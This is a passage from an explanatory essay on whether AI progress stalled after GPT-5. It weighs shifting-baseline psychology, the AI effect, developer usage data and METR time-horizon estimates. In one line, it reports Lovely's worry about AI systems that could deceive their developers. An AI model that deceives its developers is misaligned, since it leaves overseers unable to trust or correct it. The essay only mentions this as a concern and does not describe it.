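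The researchers also applied their moving baseline to 40 simulations of a century of severe warming. Temperatures rose far above 1981–2010 levels, but they were usually only a little higher than what people would by then consider normal, and in 26% of years they were lower. A steady trend with some variation can therefore produce many moments that feel like a reversal. Something similar may have happened with GPT-5's fast model, which some users found worse than GPT-4o even though the longer trend was upwards.

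The timescale is the biggest obstacle to applying this study to AI. If people had judged GPT-5 in August 2025 against models from two to eight years earlier, they would have compared it with models from August 2017 to August 2023. GPT-4 was among the newest of these, and most of the others could barely hold a conversation, so GPT-5 would have seemed like a huge improvement. Getting used to progress can explain the disappointment only if people's standards for AI rise within months.

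People's standards might adjust much faster for chatbots than for the weather if they depend on the number of experiences rather than the time that passes. The weather study compared each week with the same week in other years, and a person experiences the third week of January only once a year, while a heavy ChatGPT user may read dozens of answers a day. Occasional users would also adapt more slowly than enthusiasts. The study didn't test whether standards depend on the number of experiences.

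### What counts as a bad answer

Experience can also change what people mean by the words they use to judge things. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed this in seven experiments with 342 Harvard students (*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, 2018). In the first, 21 students saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, from very purple to very blue, and pressed a key to say whether each was blue. Half of the first 200 dots came from the blue end of the range. For some students, that share then fell in steps to 6%. Those students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue, while students who kept seeing the original mixture did not.

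Warning students about the change didn't prevent the effect, and neither did telling them to be consistent, even with a $10 bonus for the five most consistent. The effect also appeared in more complicated judgements. When threatening faces became rare, students began to see more neutral faces as threatening, and when unethical research proposals became rare, they rejected ambiguous ones that they would previously have approved.

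A similar change could happen with chatbots. In 2023, a user might have called an answer bad because it cited a made-up court case. As such errors become rarer, the same user might start calling answers bad because they are long-winded or miss a nuance. The user could then complain as often as before, even though the model has improved a great deal.

One of the seven experiments looks especially relevant because the researchers made blue dots more common instead of rarer. The students became stricter about what counted as blue, much as a user who gets many good answers might become stricter about what counts as good. *New research suggests a basic cognitive mechanism underlies the normalization of thin female bodies* (Dolan, 2022) describes a result closer to everyday life, in which women who saw many thin bodies changed which bodies they considered normal weight.

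Lovely's frog fable depends on the water heating slowly, but when Levari and colleagues compared a gradual fall in blue dots with a sudden one, students' concept of blue widened about as much either way. With only 37 students in three groups, the experiment was too small to rule out a modest difference, perhaps up to a third as large as the effect itself. Still, it suggests that people might have raised their standards just as much if OpenAI had released one much better model instead of a series of slightly better ones. Gradual releases may hide progress for other reasons, though.

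These results may not apply to AI progress. The colours in the experiments stayed within a fixed range and only their frequency changed, whereas new AI models extend the range by producing answers better than any their users have seen before. Other research has also found the opposite effect. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) note that in visual search, people usually miss more targets when targets are rare, and become more reluctant to call an ambiguous item a target.

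Which effect applies to chatbots may depend on what the user is doing. Someone judging whether an answer is good is sorting it into a category, like the students with the dots, and may grow harder to please as errors become rarer. Someone checking a long report for a false figure is searching for a target. As errors become rarer, this person may miss a larger share of them and come to think the model is better than it is. This is a guess, since neither group of researchers studied AI answers.

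### Why some improvements go unnoticed

People also seem to need more evidence to believe in an improvement than in a decline. In *Negativity Can Be Pretty Human, Turns Out*, Jacobs reports on ten studies by Ed O'Brien and Nadav Klein of the University of Chicago. In one, 239 people read eight scenarios about gradual change. For example, they said how many poor performances would convince them that a good athlete was in lasting decline, and how many good ones would convince them that a poor athlete had made a lasting improvement. In every scenario, they needed less evidence of decline than of improvement.

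In another study, 500 people looked at an ambiguous graph that supposedly showed the American economy from the 1950s to the 2000s. The researchers told half of them that it showed improvement and the other half that it showed decline. People who thought it showed decline were more likely than the others to see a real trend in it rather than noise.

According to Chicago Booth's *The moral tipping point*, the same pair found a similar asymmetry in judgements of character, with people wanting more evidence that someone has become a better person than that they have become a worse one. O'Brien's later review, *When Small Signs of Change Add Up*, distinguishes the point at which people recognise a change from the point at which it occurs, and treats recognition as a psychological process.

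Early failures could badly hurt a new AI model's reputation in its first week. In August 2025, a screenshot of GPT-5 failing a simple equation could convince readers within minutes that it was a step back. People might need to use it successfully many times before they believed it had improved, and by then a newer model might be on its way. Someone who has received an invented source from a chatbot may also have trouble trusting it again, however much it improves.

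A person who had never seen a chatbot could show the same bias on the first day, before getting used to anything, so the asymmetry is as much an alternative to habituation as evidence for it. Its direction also depends on what people count as improvement. For someone who fears losing their job to AI, a more capable model is a change for the worse. O'Brien and Klein's findings suggest that this person would be quicker than an enthusiast to believe in AI progress. Nobody seems to have tested this.

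The way people encounter a change also affects how they perceive it. Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, ran experiments with 799 people. Some saw a graph of winter temperatures rising gradually in a fictional town, while others saw whether the town's lake had frozen each winter. The researchers matched the strength of the trend in the two sets of data, but people who saw the lake data thought climate change had affected the town more. The difference was 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54), so a randomly chosen person from the lake group would give a higher rating than one from the temperature group about 61% of the time.

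*Informing the Boiling Frog*, an account of the research on Springer Nature Communities, adds that people who saw the lake data also perceived a larger change in temperature than people who saw the temperatures themselves. The result held with real lake and temperature data. Grist reports that the yes-or-no lake data made the changes seem more abrupt.

AI progress comes in both forms. A benchmark score that rises from 60% to 65% resembles the temperature graph, while a model that can suddenly hold a conversation, or complete a job that no earlier model could finish, resembles a lake that stops freezing. This might help explain why ChatGPT's first months felt so dramatic. According to Obsolete, the original GPT-3 could barely follow instructions, but its successors could, so users saw a new ability appear. Much of what changed between o3 and GPT-5 was a matter of degree, such as fewer errors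 and shorter waits.

Even a chart of AI progress can look calm or frightening depending on what it measures. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares two common graphs: an index of general capability that rises in a shallow straight line, and METR's time horizons, which curve upwards. If hours of work measured capability directly, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be bigger than all earlier progress combined. The essay argues that there is no agreed unit of AI capability, so neither graph shows the true shape of the curve.

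The lake experiments used made-up data, which made it possible to match the trends in their graphs. With graphs of AI progress, a reader who finds one more impressive may be responding to the presentation or to a real difference in what the graphs measure. The experiments also had people look at charts for a few minutes. Most people form their opinion of AI by using it at work or hearing about it from others, so a finding about charts may not apply to them.

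### Forgetting an old model and never having used one

Two people can have the same low opinion of recent AI progress for different reasons. One may have used GPT-4 in 2023 and forgotten how limited it was, while the other first opened ChatGPT in 2025 and never used GPT-4. In a 2009 review of the evidence for shifting baselines in conservation, Sarah Papworth and colleagues called forgetting past conditions personal amnesia and never having known them generational amnesia. They also insisted that researchers show a real change in the environment before diagnosing either, since a person who reports no change may be right.

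Pauly described a shift in standards that came from young fisheries scientists entering the field. Moore and colleagues found that people's idea of normal weather can shift much faster than one generation replaces another, so individuals must have changed their own standards. In AI both kinds of shift happen at once, because new users keep arriving while existing users gain experience. Chen and colleagues found signs of both among people voting in the Arena.

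People who have forgotten the older models need a different remedy from people who never used them. A veteran who uses GPT-4 again should quickly remember how it compares with newer models, as Peter Gostev did when he could hardly find an interesting task for it. A newcomer would be learning what AI was like in 2023 for the first time. Both would need access to an old model, which most ordinary ChatGPT users don't have.

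Neither remedy would change the mind of someone who remembers GPT-4 well but is choosing between GPT-5 and Claude. Much of the disappointment with GPT-5 could have come from people like this, who were comparing it with its current rivals, rather than from the poor memory that advocates of the shifting-baseline view tend to blame.

### The AI effect

The idea of intelligence itself seems to have shifted in a similar way over decades. Once a computer can do something that used to require a clever person, people often stop regarding it as a sign of intelligence. Researchers call this the AI effect, which the computer scientist Larry Tesler summarized as "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet." Pamela McCorduck, a historian of the field, wrote in the 1970s that whenever someone got a computer to do something new, such as playing good checkers, critics would reply that it wasn't thinking.

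Chess is the standard example. For much of the twentieth century, many people thought a machine would need real intelligence to play it at the highest level. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and people soon came to see chess as a matter of fast calculation. Reading printed text and planning a route also stopped seeming to require intelligence once machines could do them, and few people today think of a navigation app as artificial intelligence.

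If the AI effect is a habit of mind, some disappointment is guaranteed, because each success removes a task from the list of things that count and the remaining distance to "real" intelligence never seems to shrink. The dot experiments may be a small-scale model of this, with people narrowing the category of intelligent behaviour as more machines enter it. But in those experiments each person's judgments changed within one sitting, while the AI effect has spanned generations of critics who may never have agreed about what intelligence was.

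The critics also had a point about chess. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that no program would beat every human player unless it was generally intelligent and could do much besides play chess. Deep Blue could only play chess. People who concluded that chess needs less intelligence than they had thought were right, and it is reasonable to change a test of intelligence when the old one turns out to be a poor measure.

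When today's models solve a task, people may dismiss the result with good reason or by reflex. If a model passes a law exam but can't handle a simple client, the exam measured less than people believed. If it can do both and people still dismiss it, that looks more like a reflex. Either way, the AI effect concerns what people are willing to call intelligent, and someone can deny that GPT-5 is intelligent while agreeing that it is far better than GPT-4. The effect makes progress feel slow mainly for people who, like Marcus, judge a new model by how far it is from general intelligence.

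## The view that gains have shrunk, and the view that they fall out of most users' sight

Two rival explanations imply that the complaints are more accurate than the shifting-baseline view suggests. One is that new models bring smaller gains than they used to, and the other is that the gains come on tasks most users never try.

### Newport and Marcus after GPT-5

Two weeks after GPT-5 came out, Newport published *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, a blog post based on his New Yorker essay. In it, he asked whether AI was already about as good as it would get for a while.

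Newport bases this view on how companies build models. In pretraining, a model learns from an enormous amount of text. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each improved greatly on their predecessors because they were larger and pretrained on more text. At some point after GPT-4, Newport writes, scaling up in this way began to yield less. From autumn 2024 companies turned to post-training, which refines a pretrained model for particular kinds of task. Newport compares pretraining to building a car and post-training to souping it up. By this comparison, o1 and o3 were tuned-up versions of models OpenAI had already built. They scored higher on certain tests, but the large practical improvements had stopped.

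Gary Marcus told Newport that he didn't hear many companies say 2025's models were much more useful to them than 2024's, even though the newer models did better on benchmarks. This is weak evidence, because it is one critic's impression of what companies say. It also differs from Newport's point, which is about how models are built rather than how useful they are to customers.

The poor reception of GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model at the time, fits Newport's account of pretraining. But he separates the two stages too sharply. Post-training also produced InstructGPT and helped make ChatGPT conversational, so much of what amazed people in late 2022 came from the stage he associates with narrow improvements.

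Some of Newport's readers shared his doubts. One, who had a PhD in a very specialised field, commented that ChatGPT was terrible at nearly everything they had trained to do. Their employer allowed only GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. When another reader promised that GPT-5 Thinking would be a huge improvement, the specialist tried it on a puzzle from work. The answer was possibly better than GPT-4.1's would have been, but it was confident nonsense, with invented references that listed the person who had posed the puzzle as an author. A different reader reported large productivity gains from o3 and xAI's Grok 4. We can't tell from a comment section which experience was more common, but the specialist was asking hard questions and still saw little progress.

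Soon after Newport wrote, AI got much better, at least at mathematics. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who marvels that models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and that AI has now solved, in 88 hours, a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar reward. Newport's narrower claim, that the gains would be focused and no longer general, could still be true. Patel says that AI has overtaken the best humans in fields where a computer can check the answers and the model can practise thousands of times. This resembles Newport's description of post-training, though Patel is far more impressed by what it can achieve.

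### Slower, more expensive or less useful

People who say that AI has stalled may mean that its capability is growing more slowly, that each gain costs more, or that each gain is worth less to them. Any of these can be true without the others. If a company has to triple its spending each year to raise its model's score by ten points, its progress is steady but increasingly expensive. Even if spending stays flat, another ten points are worth nothing to a customer whose hardest job could already be done by last year's model.

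To find out whether capability is growing more slowly, we need long-running tests that haven't saturated. Neither user complaints nor a rising research budget can settle the question.

Smith reports that Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found in November 2026 that progress had sped up but that each unit of it cost developers more than the last. Users don't see research budgets, so they would notice the rising cost only if a developer raised prices, tightened usage limits or held back its best models. Altman said in August 2025 that OpenAI was holding back its best models because it lacked computing capacity.

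Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected more than 21,000 listed prices for AI models from 86 providers. Statistical agencies usually track software prices by comparing each product's price with its own price a little earlier. By this method, AI prices fell by about 10% a year over 2025 and 2026. But the method doesn't count the gain when a customer switches to a much better model at the same price, so it hides progress much as a shifting baseline does. When Zhu adjusted for quality using benchmark scores, prices fell by about half each year.

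Yet the price of a completed task stopped falling. Reasoning models produce so much text while working through a problem that tokens per task rose faster than the price per token fell. A business that pays by the token could therefore have access to far better models without saving money on each task. The quality adjustment is also sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. When Zhu left out benchmarks whose questions the models may have seen in training, the ranking of models hardly changed, but the annual rate of price change shifted by two-thirds of the original estimate.

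The third claim, that gains are worth less, is about people's needs, so the most direct evidence is what they choose and what they will pay extra for. By 2026 the argument had largely shifted to this claim and to cost.

### Naam on diminishing returns

The science-fiction author and futurist Ramez Naam is often sceptical of the grandest claims about AI, but he doesn't think it has stalled. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) disputes the idea that AI's abilities will soon explode as each generation builds a better successor faster than the last one did. He estimates that this feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger than it is now just to sustain itself.

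In Smith's summary, Naam argues that OpenAI's own data show AI automating only short pieces of the research process, and that each further increase in capability speeds up research by less. Naam also argues that faster progress would need exponentially more computing power and money, and he sees no sign so far that progress is accelerating.

He nonetheless expects "incredibly rapid AI progress by the standards of nearly any other technology". His case is about whether gains will snowball, and progress can be rapid without snowballing. His case does support the claim that each gain takes more resources than the last. If he is right, a shortage of chips or money would slow capability gains. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's study of Anthropic the other way, as evidence that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as before, with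 no strong diminishing returns in view.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, November 2026) bears more directly on how AI feels to use. It compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with OpenAI's and Google's figures for research tasks that AI completes inside those companies. At an 80% success rate, which is stricter than the usual 50%, the benchmark-based horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's for the same models. The benchmark trend put the best models of 1 September 2026 at 26.7 hours, but Naam's ratios for that date imply internal horizons of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google.

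Naam's explanation is that benchmarks need tasks with a clear right or wrong outcome, because a program has to mark them, whereas real work is messy. This could make someone feel that progress has stalled even if their standards haven't changed. They might read that AI can do a day's work, then give it an ordinary job with vague instructions and half the information missing, and have to fix the result.

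A gap between performance on tests and at work doesn't show that work with AI isn't improving, since both could be rising. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. That is better evidence, but it covers only a few months, and researchers probably give a better model harder problems, which would make their success rate rise by less than the model's ability.

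### Developers and the most advanced models

In October 2026 the most direct evidence on what gains are worth came from The Information's *Leading-Edge AI Models Are Losing Their Allure With Developers*. Its main figure is the share of OpenRouter use handled by the top ten high-performance models, which fell from 55% in the first quarter of 2025 to 14% in the third quarter of 2026, according to *AI模型遭遇消费降级*, Li Jia's (李佳) article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The explanation is that cheap models have become good enough, so companies now send routine work to them and save the most expensive models for complex reasoning and professional analysis.

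Other figures suggest the same. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that in August 2026 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, handled 56% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway. These models are usually cheaper than the leading closed ones. *Estimate Finds a Weaker Link Between Model Intelligence and Developer Traffic* (EconoTimes, 2026) says that a model ten points more intelligent than another now attracts about 20% more developer traffic, down from nearly 69% at the end of 2025. EconoTimes doesn't say who made this estimate or how they measured intelligence, so the estimate deserves less weight than the other two figures.

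The top models' share of tokens can fall while their use grows. They would have handled fewer tokens than before only if OpenRouter's total had grown less than fourfold (55 ÷ 14 ≈ 3.9) over those eighteen months. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) reports 44-fold growth between early January and mid-November 2026 alone. Developers very probably sent more work to the most advanced models than ever, and far more still to cheap ones. Their spending also rose 7.6-fold over the same months. A list of ten models also tends to lose share as a catalogue grows, and OpenRouter now offers about 400.

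Selland (2026), in *Are Frontier Models Overshooting?*, shows how easily such data can mislead. He was looking for what the business scholar Clayton Christensen called overshooting, when a market leader supplies more performance than mainstream customers can use. After about six weeks of daily OpenRouter figures, he seemed to have found it. Use of models costing at least $5 per million input tokens had fallen 34%, while total use had grown 68%.

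The fall came from one company, which had cut the price of one model from $5 to $2. The cut moved that model's traffic out of the expensive category, though no customer had changed their behaviour. With that price held constant, use of expensive models rose by 2%. But the whole market grew by 68%, so their share still fell by about two-fifths, and Selland's corrected figures remain consistent with the direction of The Information's report.

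These figures count tokens, so they give most weight to applications that make very many requests. An online shop that sorts a million customer emails uses many more tokens than an engineer with one difficult bug. The shop may need only a cheap model, while the engineer may value every improvement in the best models. Cheap models' share of tokens could then rise even if people with the hardest problems wanted better models as much as ever.

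The cheap models are also improving. A developer who moves from 2025's best model to a cheaper one of similar quality in 2026 benefits from progress by paying less. The quick switching that Cawley reported from Vercel's gateway suggests that developers aren't bored with new models, but seem to want them at lower prices.

Selland proposes testing whether customers are getting more capability than they need by trying real business tasks, such as extracting details from forms or writing database queries, on progressively cheaper models. The researcher would first publish a pass mark, then look for the cheapest model that reaches it. If the same cheap model kept passing year after year, better models would be adding little to those tasks. The test would not capture new tasks that businesses take on only because a better model makes them possible.

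### Lovely's essay on invisible progress

Garrison Lovely (2025) gave an early version of the other explanation before GPT-5, in *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible*, an essay published in TIME on 8 January that year. He argued that progress hadn't stalled but had "become invisible to most people". He was responding to articles about AI hitting a wall, which had followed a remark by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that simply making models bigger no longer brought proportional gains.

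Lovely had recently thought otherwise. In a companion post, *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?* (2025), he recalls writing in June 2024 that the improvements since GPT-4 had been only marginal, and predicting that GPT-5 would disappoint. By January he thought he had been wrong about the improvements, mainly because of reasoning models. His prediction about GPT-5 came true seven months later.

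The essay's evidence comes from expert work. In June 2023, the best model barely beat random guessing on the hardest set of PhD-level science questions. In September 2024, o1 overtook human experts in the relevant fields, and in December o3 improved on o1's scores by about 10%. On SWE-bench Verified, the top score rose from 4.4% to about 72% in a year. (Obsolete's lower figure for GPT-5 isn't comparable, because scores on this test depend heavily on the software built around a model.) Most people don't do graduate-level science or repair large programs, so they had no chance to notice these gains.

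Lovely also describes a METR contest between AI agents and machine-learning engineers on newly written research tasks. The agents did better than the engineers when given two hours. With more time, the median engineer pulled ahead, though the best agents still beat more than a third of the engineers at eight hours. This suggests a limit to the hidden progress of late 2024, since the agents lost their advantage on longer work.

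Meanwhile, ordinary users still came across chatbots that couldn't count the letters in "strawberry". Lovely feared that such mistakes would lead the public and politicians to dismiss AI's advances, leaving governments unprepared for systems that could speed up AI research or deceive their developers.

Some of this progress was invisible simply because the public didn't have access to it yet. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but didn't release it until April 2025, after the essay appeared. Lovely complains that many news sites ignored the announcement, but people also had no way to see the gains for themselves.

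Lovely conceded that the year's improvements might not add up to as big an overall leap as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and that such a jump might never happen again. This is close to Newport's view, and both think the gains after GPT-4 were concentrated in technical fields. Newport sees this as a sign that general progress had faltered, but Lovely thinks these fields may matter most, because better programming and research could speed up everything else, including AI development.

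### How the same model can improve a lot or a little

Suppose a new model answers 98% of easy questions correctly, up from 95%, and 60% of hard ones, up from 10%. A person's gain depends on the mix of questions they ask. If 95% of someone's questions are easy, the old model was right 0.95 × 95% + 0.05 × 10% = 90.75% of the time, and the new one is right 0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 60% = 96.1% of the time.

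| Questions asked | Old model correct | New model correct | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% easy, 5% hard | 90.75% | 96.1% | 5.35 points |
| 50% easy, 50% hard | 52.5% | 79% | 26.5 points |

The second user gains about five times as much as the first. The first user's five-point gain is also hard to notice in daily use. If the first user asks ten questions a week, and mistakes occur independently, there is a 52% chance in a given week that the new model makes at least as many mistakes as the old one would have. For the second user, the chance is only 15%. The first user can easily go several weeks without a reason to think the new model is better.

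Nearly half of the first user's gain comes from the one question in twenty that is hard. People tend to stop asking a chatbot for things it gets wrong nine times out of ten, and a user who has given up on hard questions gains only three points. Improvements may stay hidden because people who saw the old model fail at a task don't try it on the new model, which is much better at it.

But both users' error rates fall by more than half, from 9.25% to 3.9% for the first user and from 47.5% to 21% for the second. Someone who checks every answer and remembers the failures might be pleased with either improvement. The argument that casual users can't see progress therefore assumes that they pay more attention to how often a model succeeds than to how much its error rate has fallen.

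The specialist who commented on Newport's blog shows another weakness. Half of their questions might be hard ones from an obscure field, where a computer can't easily check the answers and the model has had little practice. If the new model gets 15% of those right, up from 10%, this user's total rises from 52.5% to 56.5%, a smaller gain than the casual user's. So people with difficult jobs will see progress only if models are improving at the kind of work they do.

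### What each explanation predicts

Under all three explanations, someone who asks everyday questions would notice little difference between one model and the next, so a complaint about this doesn't favour any of them. The explanations do lead to different predictions about other observations.

| Observation | People get used to progress | Gains have shrunk | Gains fall on tasks most users never try |
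|---|---|---|---|
| The same people rate the same answers again a year later | Lower ratings | Similar ratings | Similar ratings |
| New models take fixed tests of hard tasks | Scores keep rising | Scores rise more slowly, if capability is what has slowed | Scores keep rising |
| A bored user goes back to last year's model for everyday questions | It seems clearly worse | It seems much the same | It seems much the same |
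| Researchers ask who feels the stall most | People who have tried the most models | People in every group | People with easy questions |

The first comparison works only if the questions stay the same. If users grow more ambitious and ask an old model harder questions, it will fail more often, and their ratings will drop even if their standards haven't changed.

A comparison of heavy and casual users would be difficult to interpret. People who have tried the most models have had the most time to raise their standards, which should make them harder to impress. But they also tend to have programming or research problems on which the newest models do much better, which should make them easier to impress. A survey could find no difference between the two groups because neither explanation holds, or because both do and their effects cancel out. To separate the effects, researchers would have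 to compare people who ask similar questions but have used AI for different lengths of time.

A casual user would have almost the same experience whether gains are worth less or appear on tasks the user doesn't attempt. The two views differ on what would happen if that user tried a harder task. If last year's model fails at it and this year's succeeds, the new model had improved in a way the user had no occasion to see. If both fail, or both succeed, the user was right that the new model offered them little.

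## Whether measured progress slowed

If AI had stalled after GPT-4, later models would score only slightly better on the same hard tests. This is hard to check because tests saturate. Most tests that GPT-3 could partly solve in 2020 were too easy for GPT-5 in 2025, and GPT-3 would have scored close to zero on most tests hard enough for GPT-5.

### From GPT-3 to GPT-5

The research organisation Epoch AI got around this by using different benchmarks for different steps. To compare GPT-3 with GPT-4, it looked for tests that AI researchers often cited in those years and that GPT-3 struggled with. It then did the same for GPT-4 and GPT-5. It wanted to capture how much progress people in the field had perceived at the time. The gains were dramatic in both periods.

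This way of choosing tests makes a large gain likely. Some benchmarks become popular because new models are starting to do well on them, so a list of tests that GPT-4 failed and people were discussing by 2025 will tend to favour GPT-5. The comparison is good evidence that GPT-5 could do things GPT-4 couldn't, but weak evidence that the two steps were equally large. Epoch AI concedes that its choice was subjective and warns that percentage points aren't all equal, since going from 90% to 95% on a test is arguably harder than from 50% to 55%.

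Another problem is that no scores were available for the original GPT-4 on three of the tests, so Epoch AI used versions from June 2023 and April 2024. It treats the results as a loose lower bound on the true gain because it assumes the later versions were better. That assumption may be wrong for the June version, which now scores slightly below the original on Epoch AI's own index of general capability.

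METR's time horizon allows a more direct comparison because it puts all three models on one scale. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the human time for a task is usually the geometric mean of the completion times of the specialists who succeed, and the model attempts each task six times. METR then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which that predicted chance is 50%.

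By this measure, Epoch AI reports a 36-fold improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and a 25-fold improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Lovely's figures were 33 and 27 because he rounded GPT-4's horizon down to five minutes. METR's original table, reproduced in *AI Doubling Rate*, lists horizons of 8.9 seconds for GPT-3 and 5.4 minutes for GPT-4.

Because the two steps took different lengths of time, we can compare their rates by counting how many times the horizon doubled and dividing the months by that number:

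- GPT-3 to GPT-4: log₂(36) ≈ 5.2 doublings in about 34 months, or one every 6.6 months.
- GPT-4 to GPT-5: log₂(25) ≈ 4.6 doublings in about 29 months, or one every 6.2 months.

The difference between 6.6 and 6.2 months is too small to count as a speed-up, because both numbers depend on an uncertain estimate for GPT-4. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) lists the original confidence interval for that model as 2.5 to 10.3 minutes. If the true figure was 10.3 minutes, the doubling time rose from 5.6 months before GPT-4 to 7.8 months after it, which would be a slowdown. If it was 2.5 minutes, the doubling time fell from 8.3 months to 5.

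METR's newer estimates, which use more tasks, support the faster of these histories. They put GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes and GPT-5 at 214, a 61-fold rise, or a doubling every 4.9 months. METR didn't retest GPT-3. If we keep GPT-3's old estimate, the rise from GPT-3 to GPT-4 shrinks to about 24-fold, or a doubling every 7.5 months. Mixing old and new estimates is risky, but on these numbers even the relative slowdown that Lovely conceded disappears.

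### The same pace over four months

Very few people went straight from GPT-4 to GPT-5 in August 2025. Those who followed AI closely moved from o3, which was less than four months old. METR's original estimates were 94 minutes for o3 and 138 for GPT-5, a rise of 47%. This is equivalent to doubling every 6.7 months, close to the average pace since GPT-3.

If the horizon doubles every 6.2 months, it grows by a factor of about 25 in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, but only about 1.5 in the 3.7 months between o3 and GPT-5. People may therefore have been right that GPT-5 was only modestly better than o3, but wrong to infer that progress had slowed.

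The revised estimates make this step larger, a 77% increase from 121 minutes for o3 to 214 for GPT-5. The confidence intervals overlap a good deal (74 to 201 minutes for o3, 117 to 480 for GPT-5), but METR explains that they show how much the estimates might change with an entirely new set of tasks. Both models faced largely the same tasks, so the gap between them is probably more reliable than the overlap suggests.

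METR's figures also show how unusual early 2023 was. GPT-3.5 had a horizon of 36 seconds in METR's original table, so GPT-4 improved on it about ninefold. ChatGPT users saw that rise of roughly 800% within 15 weeks, while the 47% rise from o3 to GPT-5 took 16. (ChatGPT's first model was a later version of GPT-3.5 than the one METR dates to March 2022, so their jump may have been somewhat smaller.)

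### How full tests create false plateaus

In August 2025 *New Scientist* reported that GPT-5's gains on many benchmarks were smaller than GPT-4's had been. When Obsolete asked which benchmarks, the article's author, Alex Wilkins, pointed to MMLU and HumanEval, a test of writing short programs. Scores on both were already close to the maximum, which left little room for improvement.

| Test | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | Later model |
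|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 44% | 86% | 93% (o3) |
| HumanEval | 0% | 67% | 93.4% (GPT-5) |
| SWE-bench Verified | No score | 2.8% (GPT-4 Turbo) | 65% (GPT-5) |

HumanEval followed the same pattern as MMLU, with scores rising 67 points and then 26 of the remaining 33. SWE-bench Verified was much harder, and its later gain was very large.

Measured by error rate instead, GPT-5's step on HumanEval was larger than GPT-4's. GPT-4 cut the error rate from 100% to 33%, a factor of three, and GPT-5 cut it to 6.6%, a factor of five. On MMLU the later step still looks smaller, since GPT-4 divided the errors by four and o3 only halved them. Error rates may not be the right measure either, particularly near the top of a test, where a few badly written questions can limit every model's score.

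Steady improvement will usually look uneven on a test scored in percentages. Suppose a model's chance of answering a question correctly is 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), where *x* is the model's ability minus the question's difficulty. A model that starts four units below the difficulty and improves by two units with each release will score about 2%, 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. The gains between releases are about 10, 38, 38 and 10 percentage points. The scores would look like a breakthrough followed by a stall, even though the model's ability rose by the same amount each time.

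Scores on SWE-bench Verified have since neared the maximum too. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8%, according to *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. That was no improvement on Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, even though METR's estimate of the time horizon rose from about five hours to about twelve between the two models. Claude Mythos Preview, a larger Anthropic model, then scored 93.9%.

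A flat score near the top of a test may mean that the test is saturated or that models have stopped improving at that kind of work, and a harder test can show which. In mathematics, it was clear by the middle of 2026 that models were still improving. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Opus 4.5 scored under 10% on the hardest tier early in the year and that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June, scored 88%. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% in September, so that test also went from nearly impossible for models to nearly saturated in about nine months.

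Fixed tests can rule out a general stall far more convincingly in mathematics and programming than in everyday writing, because nobody can produce a much harder version of a task like writing a condolence letter and give it a clear right answer.

### METR's faster trend and its upper limit

METR originally found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The January 2026 revision expanded the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. The long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days, but the estimate for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The new estimate for the period since 2024 was 89 days.

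A doubling every 196 days multiplies the horizon by about 3.6 in a year. A doubling every 89 days multiplies it by about 17.

The revision is a reason for caution, because the estimates moved even though the models stayed the same. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks this happened mainly because the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulties. A research group that chose other reasonable tasks could get a noticeably different trend. But it would have to choose very different tasks to find a slowdown, since the confidence interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days.

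In March 2026, METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. Opus 4.5, released about four and a half months before Mythos Preview, had a horizon of 320 minutes. The 89-day trend would have raised that to a little over 15 hours by the time Mythos Preview came out, so 16 hours is almost exactly what we'd expect.

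But the interval is too wide for this one result to show whether progress was slowing down, speeding up or continuing as before. A horizon of 8.5 hours would mean it had doubled about every 200 days since Opus 4.5, which is the old seven-month pace, while 55 hours would mean it had doubled every six weeks.

METR's tasks had become too easy. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and its *Progress Report* (2026) describes even the enlarged task set as nearly saturated. By early September 2026, METR had not added a model to its public page since Mythos Preview in May, and GPT-5.5 was among those without an estimate. If the graph goes flat or stops, it may only be because METR has run out of hard enough tasks.

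Even below 16 hours, the human times are open to question. A review of METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, criticizes METR for limiting people to eight hours and counting only those who finished. Those who gave up would presumably have needed longer, so leaving them out makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. But METR's contractors lack the background knowledge of someone who does the work every day, which makes tasks look longer. METR timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks, and the times for the other 26 are estimates.

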